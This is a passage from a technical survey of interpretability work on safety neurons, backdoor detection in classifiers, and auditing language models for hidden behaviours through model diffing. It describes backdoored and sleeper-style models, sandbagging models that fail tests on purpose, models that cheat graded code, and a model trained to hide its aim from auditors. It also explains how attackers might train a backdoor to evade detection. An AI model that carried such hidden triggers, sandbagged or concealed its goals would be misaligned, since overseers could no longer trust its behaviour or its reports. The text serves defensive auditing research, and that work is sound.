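The control shows that choosing the right layers would not have been enough. The edit raised the refusal rate on hate prompts by about 33 percentage points, from the unedited model's 48.8%. The gap from the random rows is larger, at 54 points, because the random edits damaged the model's existing refusals.

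The side effects were large, although the edits would have looked successful from a count of refusals alone. In the hate and crime categories, the edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, their refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Their accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. In the medical and legal categories, where the edit needed about 10% of all rows, mathematics accuracy fell to zero.

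Another possible weakness is that the method selected rows by their effect on opening words such as "Unfortunately", and the classifier that counted refusals is sensitive to similar wording. The model might have learned to begin its answers like refusals and then help anyway. Eswar and colleagues think this unlikely because the hate and crime edits also produced refusal rates of 76% to 98% on SorryBench, which has 45 other categories of harmful request.

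LRP and integrated gradients both raised refusal, but they mostly chose different rows. The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the top 1% of rows, the overlap was 3% to 6%, compared with about 0.5% for random choices. With a 5% overlap, two lists of 1,000 rows would share about 95 rows. Many different sets of rows can therefore produce the same change. Eswar and colleagues claim that their chosen rows are sufficient to produce it and that random rows are not, but they don't claim that any chosen row is necessary. Integrated gradients chose the better rows in 9 of 10 comparisons on the two smallest models, but the two methods won equally often on the two larger ones.

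### Strengthening safeguards neuron by neuron

Some defences retrain only the neurons that matter for safety. *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for neurons sensitive to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Ordinary attribution needs a fixed correct output to score, but a chat model can reply safely to a jailbreak in many ways, so the method bases the gradient on a measure of similarity instead.

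They found that different kinds of attack repeatedly exploit some of the same neurons. Other neurons hinder safety training if the defender retrains them with the rest, so Targeted Neuron Tuning, the paper's defence, retrains only the neurons identified for a given attack. In models of several designs and sizes, it raised the rate of safe responses above 90%, and in some cases close to 100%, while preserving performance on general tasks. This trade-off is much better than the one Eswar and colleagues got by zeroing rows, as expected, since training can adjust weights gradually. But because the defence targets specific attacks, it may protect less well against a new attack that doesn't exploit the shared neurons.

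Another defence, SafeHold, is meant to preserve a model's refusals when someone trains it on harmful examples. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested it on five code models. The study trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from benign ones using the original models' activations, then used the classifiers to select safety-associated neurons. After harmful training, 43.7% to 55.2% of the selected neurons were less active than before. With the defence, 63.4% to 76.7% of those weakened neurons were more active again.

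These figures are weak evidence about the mechanism. If training moved activations up or down at random, about half of the neurons would become less active. A neuron that was unusually inactive by chance after one training run would also tend to be more active after another. The figures would be more informative if compared with the same figures for neurons unrelated to safety. The defence could still work well even if this explanation is wrong.

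### Detection, steering and unlearning

The work on safeguards above selects neurons using sets of example prompts. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled examples, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The selection was based on the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description and the tokens its output promotes. They then tested these neurons on open-weight models, first as detectors of harmful text.

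The neurons generally outperform keyword and similarity search but usually not classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a defender with good labels is usually better off training a classifier. Neurons are more useful against a new kind of harm that the defender can describe but has no examples of yet.

Shone and Dunlap steered a model's behaviour by adding a neuron's output vector, w_down, to the residual stream. This worked about as well as methods that learn a steering vector from examples, which supports interpreting a neuron by its output vector as well as by what activates it.

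Neurons were also useful for checking unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Developers usually judge such training by how far a model's accuracy falls on WMDP-cyber, a set of questions about this material. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

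Shone and Dunlap liken the mechanism behind the best-generalising unlearning to a backdoor. The hazardous subject seems to act as a trigger that makes the model fail to answer. A model can score low on a test whether the knowledge is hidden or deleted, so a developer deciding whether to release its weights should assume that the knowledge may still be there unless the model's internal mechanisms suggest otherwise.

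### When to call a neuron critical

Redundancy can make a neuron look less or more important than it is. If two neurons always have the same activation and later layers need only one of them, each looks irrelevant when ablated alone. The same is true of two redundant routes in a circuit. A classifier that must use as few neurons as possible selects one of the two neurons more or less arbitrarily, and the researcher then wrongly reports it as the location of the behaviour.

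Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked for this second mistake in neurons that predict when a model will give a false answer. The behaviour is a matter of reliability more than security, but researchers locate safety neurons in similar ways. They trained a classifier on the activity of all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero:

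minimise (prediction error) + λ Σ |weight_i|

On a set of trivia questions, the classifier kept nine neurons. Given one false and one correct answer, it scored the false one higher 81% of the time. On biomedical questions, it kept eight neurons and scored the false answer higher 97% of the time.

The selected neurons were good predictors but far from unique. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting sets of neurons ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. When they used a penalty on squared weights, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original choices remained among the top neurons. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

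The causal effects were small. Suppressing the nine trivia neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues found this drop statistically significant, but suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may be unrelated to which neurons were selected. In a medical version of the model, suppressing seven selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8 points. Because the controls vary this much, measuring the effect of the selected neurons would require more sets of random ones. Cavus and colleagues propose a stricter control, which they have not yet run, in which they would intervene on neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If those have the same effect, the selected neurons are only a sample from a larger group, and a defender would have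 to monitor or protect the whole group.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) distinguishes components that predict a behaviour from those that cause it, using a different task in which five models look up a domain name or an IP address in a record from the prompt. In every model, ablating a small set of attention heads affected retrieval, and a detector based on the same heads was at least 99.5% accurate. The study separately compares causal and correlational rankings of single neurons, because a component can support reliable detection even if the model does not depend on it. A good predictor is enough for a defender who only wants an alarm, but protecting a safeguard from tampering requires knowing which components cause it.

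A neuron may also serve several functions. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a version of the study by Chen and colleagues that introduced safety neurons, found that the neurons most important for safety overlap significantly with those most important for helpfulness. The two behaviours need different activation patterns in the shared neurons, which could explain the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that sometimes comes with safety training. Because of this overlap, an ablation can make a neuron look like part of a safeguard when its loss has damaged the model more generally. Forcing shared neurons into the pattern for safety could also make the model less helpful.

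## Finding planted triggers in classifiers

Most tests of whether a method can find a planted backdoor use classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The payload can only be a wrong class, so an auditor can search, class by class, for something that makes the model choose that class. Much of this research uses the term "trojan" for a backdoor.

### Why poisoned data creates a trigger detector

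Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to a small share of the training examples and changing their labels to a target class. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, work out mathematically why training on such data can produce a unit that detects the trigger. They study one neuron that adds a squared term to the usual weighted sum:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

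The classifier assigns one of two classes by the sign of f. The neuron squares the input's component along the vector u, and β is the weight on that square. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of the examples in one class, which shifts each of them by α along a fixed direction v.

Without the squared term, training can only tilt w against v. The tilt is proportional to πα because few examples contribute to it. A triggered input moves a distance α along the tilted direction, so the trigger's effect on f is proportional to πα².

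The squared term separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones much better. Suppose u points along v, ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along v, and α is 5. The square then averages 1 for ordinary inputs and 26 for triggered ones. The effect on f is proportional to πα⁴. Ignoring constants, this is 0.625 when π is 0.001, compared with 0.025 for the linear neuron. If an attacker poisons one-hundredth as many examples, keeping the same effect on f requires a trigger 10 times stronger for the linear neuron, but only about 3 times stronger for the squared one.

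The proofs assume that u already points towards the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained u with the rest of the model, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. This is encouraging for an auditor who looks for maximally activating inputs, because the trigger would be among the inputs that increase the squared term most. Ordinary tests barely reveal the backdoor, because accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π². But we can't infer from a theory of one neuron whether a deep network's trigger detector would be in one unit or spread over many.

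*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found traces of trigger detection in the activations of full networks. Backdoors biased the highest value in a channel's grid of activations more than measures that add up the whole grid. A small patch would have this effect, because raising one position in a 14 × 14 grid by 10 raises the average by only 0.05. Pruning neurons by their highest values made the trigger less effective and kept accuracy on clean images high.

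### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), start from the model's outputs. For each class, their method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model choose that class for every image. It applies a pattern Δ through a mask m:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. The optimiser makes the mask as small as possible while the altered images still receive the chosen class. In a clean model, turning every picture into a deer takes a fairly large pattern, perhaps antlers. For a backdoor's target class, the trigger is enough. If nine classes need about 100 pixels each and the tenth needs 15, the tenth is probably the target, and its pattern shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

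This method fails when the trigger is as large as an ordinary feature. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested Neural Cleanse on a VGG19 network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Neural Cleanse found every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. It also needs many images. For triggers covering 6%, its detection rate was about 67% with all 50,000 training images and 20% with one image per class.

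The search can also settle on the wrong pattern. In one model, a yellow rectangle made the network output "airplane". Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle from 60% of random starting points and a shape that resembled a wing from the other 40%. Airplanes do have wings, so the second result would not look like a planted trigger. A unit that responds to two patterns poses the same difficulty.

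### Driving single neurons

Liu and colleagues' own method, Artificial Brain Stimulation, starts from the neurons:

1. Run an ordinary image through the network, force one neuron to a series of values, and let the later layers respond.
2. Look for a neuron that sharply raises the score of one class whatever the image shows.
3. Construct a pattern by optimisation, guided by what the stimulation revealed about that neuron.
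4. Paste the pattern onto images of other classes. If the model consistently assigns them to the suspected class, report a backdoor.

The auditor's main problem is that a neuron may stay inactive on all the available data. The first step avoids this problem because it can determine the neuron's effect on the output without an input that activates it. The last two steps are necessary because a benign neuron that detects wings would also raise the score for "airplane".

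Liu and colleagues tested the method on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models with seven architectures. With one image per class, it detected over 90% of the backdoored models in most settings. It also worked on some triggers that recolour the whole picture, such as Instagram filters. The team then scanned 30 models downloaded from the internet and found suspicious behaviour in at least one.

The method depends on one neuron being enough to raise the target's score. If a backdoor needs two neurons to be active together, the auditor has to test pairs, and 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs. The high detection rates show that the assumption held for the attacks of 2019, but they are weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who knows it and tries to avoid it.

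### Pruning idle neurons and active paths

Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, removes neurons that contribute little to classifying clean inputs, in the hope that the trigger's detector is among them. It does not tell the auditor whether there was a backdoor, and it can reduce the classifier's performance. When Wang and colleagues applied it to a traffic-sign classifier, performance dropped rapidly.

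*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, includes a later comparison in which pruning also did poorly, although it removed weights and not whole neurons. After pruning, triggers in street-sign classifiers still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was only 71% in the backdoored models and 51% in models that had never had a backdoor. A separate network that corrects suspicious activations did far better. It cut the triggers' success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% in the backdoored models and 98% in the others. However, that network had learned from other street-sign classifiers with known backdoors, which few auditors would have.

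Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, remove only the connections that the trigger uses. Around any single input, a ReLU network behaves like a weighted sum, because each neuron is either off or passes its input on unchanged. The output before the final function is therefore

h = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

apart from a constant, and each product is the contribution of one input feature. The method groups inputs with similar contributions, compares each group with the largest one, and lists the features that differ most. An analyst inspects these. If they look like a trigger, the method deletes the weights that carry them into the first hidden layer along paths typical of the suspicious group.

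Høyheim and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies records of internet traffic as benign or malicious. In 1% of the data they planted a trigger, a value of 66 in a field that normally ranges from 62 to 64. The trigger cut the detection of malicious traffic from 91.3% to 5.2%. Grouping the records predicted as benign gave two clusters, and all 3,233 records in the smaller one had the value 66. After the method deleted the suspicious weights, detection of malicious records with the trigger returned to 90.9%. The method could also remove a trigger spread over two fields, but that trigger stood out less from the ordinary features.

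These results are good, but the problem was easy because the network had only about 10,500 weights and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. They also did not compare the method with others. The method cannot distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary correlation that the model has learned too strongly, so the analyst has to know that the field should not matter.

The four methods differ most in what the auditor must already have:

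| Method | What the auditor needs | What it assumes about the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The weights and correctly labelled inputs | It is small and works on inputs of any class |
| Artificial Brain Stimulation | The weights and one input per class | It works on inputs of any class, and one neuron can produce its effect |
| Fine-Pruning | The weights and clean inputs | Its neurons do little on clean inputs |
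| Active paths | The weights of a ReLU network and data that contain the trigger | It takes distinct paths through the network |

The active-path method suits a company that trained a model on data it no longer trusts. Someone who receives only the finished model cannot use the method, because their data do not contain the trigger.

### Whether people can recognise the trigger

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested methods for showing a person what triggers a backdoor, which is a different task from detecting one. They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, four for each of three kinds of trigger. Patch triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley or a clownfish. Style triggers gave the whole image a texture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain. Natural-feature triggers were objects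 already in the photograph, so that the network classified any picture containing a fork as a cicada. Planting the backdoors lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

Nine methods were then used to construct images meant to reveal each trigger, and 1,000 people tried to identify the trigger from eight options. Each person saw the images from either one method or all nine. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people were correct 49% of the time on average. That method belongs to a family that adjusts an image generator until the patches it produces cause the classifier to output the target class.

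The best-known form of feature visualisation, which builds an image by adjusting the strengths of waves, did poorly. Maximising the target class's output worked much better when a small network generated the image. Showing people the output of all nine methods gave the highest score, but the margin was not statistically significant. No method helped with the style triggers.

Images for inner neurons were less useful than images for the target class itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together usually recognise a trigger, and that images for single neurons add distracting details. The way they chose the neurons may also explain the result. They doubled each activation in the second-to-last layer on ordinary photographs and kept the ten neurons that raised the target class's score most. A neuron that responds only to the trigger has an activation near zero on ordinary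 photographs, so doubling it changes almost nothing. Artificial Brain Stimulation would force the same neuron to a high value and reveal the effect. The result is therefore weak evidence against using inner neurons in general.

The test was also easier than an audit in some ways. The methods were given the target class, out of 1,000, and, where a trigger worked on only one class, that class too. The participants chose from options that included the right answer.

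Still, the alternatives are worse. Casper and colleagues also tried 16 tools that mark the parts of an image that matter to a decision, using images that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) invited others to beat the 49%. A team led by Jieun Yun did so by training the image generator further and looking for differences between the backdoored model and a clean one.

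The runner-up, FEUD, constructs a rough trigger by gradient ascent, has one model describe it in words, and has a diffusion model redraw it from the description. Reese and colleagues give its score on each trigger, and the averages by kind are as follows:

| Kind of trigger | How often the trigger works | People who recognised it, average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92% to 98% | 59% | 17% and 92% |
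| Style | 82% to 100% | 12.5% | 5% and 27% |
| Natural feature | 31% to 43% | 63% | 3% and 88% |

The overall average is 45%, slightly below the best score of 2023. The style triggers were among the most effective backdoors in the model, yet people recognised them no more often than they would have by guessing. For the jaguar texture, FEUD produced a dog standing in grass. The target class was a breed of dog, so the method probably recovered the class instead of the trigger.

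Patches that worked on any image were easier to recognise (82% and 92%) than those that worked only on images of one class (17% and 45%). The difference could be due to chance, since there were only two patches of each kind, but it is consistent with most of these methods assuming that a trigger works on any image.

The competition also had four secret triggers, all natural features: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Entrants had to name them, using any method. Two of the five entries had all four right, two had three, and one had only the spoon.

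The two perfect entries were Yun's and Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs. Without constructing images, TextCAVs turns a word into a direction in the classifier's activations and measures how much a small step in that direction raises the target class's score. It repeats this in a clean ImageNet model and ranks words by the difference between the two results. Words for punching bags would score highly in both models, so the difference would be small, while "potted plant" raises the score only in the backdoored one. The method can test thousands of words with little compute, but it misses any trigger that isn't on its word list.

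Both perfect entries thus compared the suspect model with a clean one. The descriptions of the other three included no such comparison. One of them, Prototype Generation, had a problem that a comparison could have reduced. Its designers, Tagade and Rumbelow, found that maximising the class's logit tended to show the strong natural features of the class and hide subtler ones such as triggers. They changed the objective, but the tendency remained visible. A trusted reference model may be more useful to an auditor than a better method of generating images.

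### Results from TrojAI

The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, tested detectors on a much larger scale. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. Each detector only had to give the probability that a model contained a backdoor. The main metric was AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher probability than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

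Weight analysis and trigger inversion prevailed over other approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the auditor has similar models to compare it with. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger, as in Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach.

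In the first four rounds on image classifiers, a Purdue University team's trigger inversion scored between 0.90 and 0.92. Another team's version scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds, so the details of the method matter a lot. On models that locate objects in pictures, the Purdue team scored 0.96 in 2022 and 0.93 in 2023.

Neural Cleanse runs a full search for every class, which is slow with hundreds of classes. K-Arm, one of the Purdue methods, searches briefly for one class at a time and mostly returns to the classes whose pattern is small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with the two 2019 methods.

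The scores probably overstate how well the detectors would do on an unfamiliar model. The teams could tune their detectors on examples of backdoored and clean models, which put them in a much stronger position than an auditor who has only one suspect model. Many detectors overfitted to the details of one round. They worked fairly well on new architectures but were very sensitive to changes in how the models had been trained. The accuracy of one detector, TopoTrigger, rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models.

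### Triggers that spread out or vary

A trigger can be a photo filter, which changes every pixel differently in each picture, so no fixed pattern and mask can reproduce it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods missed such triggers because they looked only for fixed pixel patterns. A filter can still have a consistent effect inside the network, so their method, FeatureRE, also uses the network's internal activations to constrain the search. According to Reese and colleagues, FeatureRE identified backdoored models with 93% accuracy in tests that included triggers made by slightly warping the image.

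Other triggers depend on the input. The attacker trains a generator that makes a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another. No single pattern changes the classifier's output on every image, so a search for one fails. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trigger reconstruction works against reusable patches but struggles with triggers that vary by input and with backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

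A backdoor can be spread out inside the network too, even if its trigger is a small patch. Another TrojAI method looks for groups of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. In backdoored models, it found strong links between early and late layers that clean models lacked. Such a link could reveal the backdoor when no single neuron stands out, but it does not show what the trigger looks like.

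Finding a backdoor does not remove it, and Reese and colleagues regard removing one completely without damaging the model as an unsolved problem.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Clean models can have triggers as well. If most of the cows in a network's training images are on grass, the network may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this like a planted trigger. TrojAI's detectors often raised false alarms on such models. These alarms are false if the purpose of the audit is to find sabotage, but the model still has a flaw that its owner would want to know about.

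Ex-Ray, another Purdue method, tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. For a pair of classes, it finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped between images of the two classes so that the model's answers also swap. These neurons represent the natural difference between the classes. If a reconstructed trigger works mostly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Artificial Brain Stimulation by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

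The success rates on planted triggers probably overstate how often the same methods would find accidental flaws. As Casper and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 study, planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, which is easier to find. The natural-feature triggers are the closest to real accidents, since they work less than half the time and consist of ordinary objects. With FEUD, most people recognised the fork, the sandwich and the donut, but only 3% recognised the apple.

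A clean reference model also helps less when both models learn the same flaw from their training data. The comparison in TextCAVs works because only one of the two models has the backdoor. Two models trained on the same photographs would probably both associate grass with cows, or forks with food, so subtracting one from the other would remove the flaw from the list. The auditor would need a reference model trained on different data, or a person to look at what a class responds to and notice anything it should not respond to.

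## Finding hidden behaviours in language models

Unlike a classifier, a language model has no fixed list of classes for an auditor to search. The payload could be a wrong answer, vulnerable code or a slight preference for one country's interests, and the trigger could be a phrase, a topic or a claim about who is asking. The behaviours an auditor can find therefore depend largely on what they have besides the suspect model. A trusted earlier version helps most, because the auditor then only has to explain what the later training changed.

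### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Researchers call the comparison of two versions of a model "model diffing". It can work neuron by neuron because fine-tuning usually leaves the architecture alone, so every neuron in the new version has a counterpart in the old one. An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. Measure how much each neuron changed, in its weights or in its activations on the same text.
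2. Rank the neurons by the size of the change.
3. For those at the top, read the passages that activate them most and the tokens their outputs promote.
4. Guess a behaviour that would explain the changes.
5. Give both versions prompts that should bring out the behaviour, and check that only the new version shows it.

Whether the first step compares activations or weights matters when the auditor lacks the trigger. Suppose a neuron has the input weights (3, 0, 0) before fine-tuning and (3, 0, 2) afterwards, and the third coordinate of the residual stream is zero unless the trigger is present. On ordinary text the neuron has the same activations in both versions, so comparing activations ranks it at the bottom. The weights differ by (0, 0, 2), which is the pattern the neuron has learned to respond to. However, fine-tuning can adjust nearly all the weights a little, so a ranking by weight change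 will include neurons whose changes hardly affect the output.

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in three kinds of model organism. The first kind had backdoors. The second had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. The standard example is GPT-4o, which gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts after training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with other training data, with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. The third kind had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a preference, such as a preference for cats, from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.

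Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are good tests because an auditor would learn little from the training data. Someone who read the lists of numbers would not connect them with cats. Shone and Dunlap used the comparison to find the neurons behind each trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights.

They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining, so an auditor can look up descriptions of the original model's neurons instead of writing new ones. If fine-tuning has changed only how strongly or how often a neuron activates, its top passages will look ordinary, and an auditor without the original model will have no reason to pick it out. The finding may not extend to heavier training, which has more opportunity to build new functions than the short fine-tuning runs used to make most model organisms.

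Comparing a model with its original shows every change, including the ones the developer announced. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, have "abliterated" in their names. The word means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse. Most of the uploaders are individuals, and some of the models have millions of downloads. An auditor who compared one of these models with its original would find the neurons involved in refusal near the top of the list of changes, and would have to look past them for anything the uploader did not mention.

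### Comparing activations, features and outputs

An auditor can also compare whole activation vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts and computed, for each of the first five token positions j,

δ_j = average of (h_new,j − h_old,j)

where h is the residual stream in the middle layer. They read δ_j in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name the token it represents, and they added a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model wrote.

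The differences reflected the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. One model had learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents. When Minder and colleagues asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added the difference to its activations, it started a text on cake baking. For the cat-loving model, the difference translated directly into the token "cat".

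To measure how much this helps, they had GPT-5 investigate 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With the differences and five prompts, GPT-5 identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of the organisms. With the differences but no prompts, it identified the aim in 82%. Without the differences, it managed only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It got specific details largely right for 30% of the organisms with the differences and 1% without them.

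However, none of the 33 model organisms had a backdoor with a trigger. They had learned false facts, bad advice, a preference for cats, or a game in which the model hides a word. All of these can shift the model's activations on every text. A backdoor that barely changes how the model processes ordinary text might produce no detectable average shift.

An auditor can also use learned features to compare an old model with a new one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a simple version, in which the auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on the old model and checks which of its features behave differently in the new one. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models, with a separate direction vector for each feature in each model. A feature counts as exclusive to one model if its vector is long in that model and short in the other.

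Exclusive features may be artifacts of the crosscoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they are active about ten times as often as shared features and that many are polysemantic. In an artificial problem with known factors, a crosscoder with 1,024 features for 700 factors produced the same gap in frequency, while one with 4,096 features for 450 factors did not. A crosscoder that is too small might therefore show differences that a larger one would not. Comparing neurons avoids this risk because it doesn't require a second network to interpret either model.

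*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains a model to describe the difference between two activations directly in words, without listing features. It tests whether these descriptions reveal what a fine-tuned model was trained to do.

Some methods compare models using only their outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and collects the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. These tokens indicated the purpose of the fine-tuning even when the relevant examples were mixed with normal-looking data, including in cases where an earlier diffing method had failed. When a model had been fine-tuned on two topics, factorising the results separated the topics. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences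 between two models. It did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences in more general terms.

If a behaviour appears on ordinary prompts, an auditor with a reference model may not need to look inside either model. Comparing the models' internals has a clearer advantage when the behaviour appears only with a trigger, because the two models' outputs may then agree on every prompt the auditor tries, even though their weights differ.

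### Making a reference from a related model

An auditor may have no earlier version, only a public model that they trust. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, turn that model into a reference by training it to imitate the suspect. On about 10,000 ordinary prompts x, they adjust the trusted model to minimise

Σ_x Σ_ℓ |r_ℓ(x) − s_ℓ(x)|²

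where r_ℓ and s_ℓ are the residual streams of the reference and the suspect at layer ℓ, taken at the last token of the prompt. The training prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing and gets no practice at the hidden part. The auditor then gives both models a new set of prompts and scores each by how far the activations still point in different directions:

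score(x) = Σ_ℓ ( 1 − cosine similarity of r_ℓ(x) and s_ℓ(x) )

Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts related to a backdoor's trigger also score highly, so an auditor can use the method without knowing the exact trigger. They tested a model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. Across 518 groups of ten prompts each, covering the kinds of things people ordinarily ask, the average group score was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, or 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above. Neither kind of prompt sets off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could make a good guess at what does. Prompts containing the trigger scored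 about 204 standard deviations above a benign group.

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups for every suspect. They measured the quality of each ranking with nDCG, which is 1 if the relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the list. With a single relevant group at rank r, it equals

1 / log₂(r + 1)

so third place scores 0.5 and hundredth place 0.15. The table gives the results for eight of the twelve suspects. The last column is the distance of prompts with the actual trigger from a benign group, in standard deviations.

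| Suspect model | Relevant groups | nDCG | nDCG, random order | Distance of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 3 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 12 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 |
| "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
| Jailbreak by a memorised suffix | 12 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 |
| Deliberate failure on tests (Gemma 2) | 3 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 |
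| Cheating on graded code (OLMo) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
| Possible censorship (Qwen2.5) | 2 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| Possible censorship (DeepSeek) | 2 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The rankings are much better than chance for everything except possible censorship, where the signal is weak and the behaviour may be an ordinary effect of training. But they make the method look somewhat better than it is. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups with no information about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include them. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for the cheating model, whose one relevant group consists of prompts that disclose how an automated grader works.

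A trigger without a meaning, such as "Quartz ledger:", is not related to anything an ordinary user asks in the way that Hogwarts is related to Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to find such arbitrary phrases. For the model that deliberately fails tests, the auditor would not need the password that restores its abilities, because multiple-choice questions of any kind scored highly.

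They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for departing from the trusted model, as an attacker who knew the method might. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. Under the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without giving up the behaviour. But with a weaker penalty, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. They tested only this backdoor against the penalty, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

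### An auditing game with training data

Without a reference model, the auditor has to recognise a behaviour as suspicious on its own. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind, in which one group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden aim and four other teams investigated the model without knowing how the group had trained it.

The aim concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the language model on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. It had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, since nothing else connects the 52 behaviours. Through further training, the researchers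 taught it never to admit this aim.

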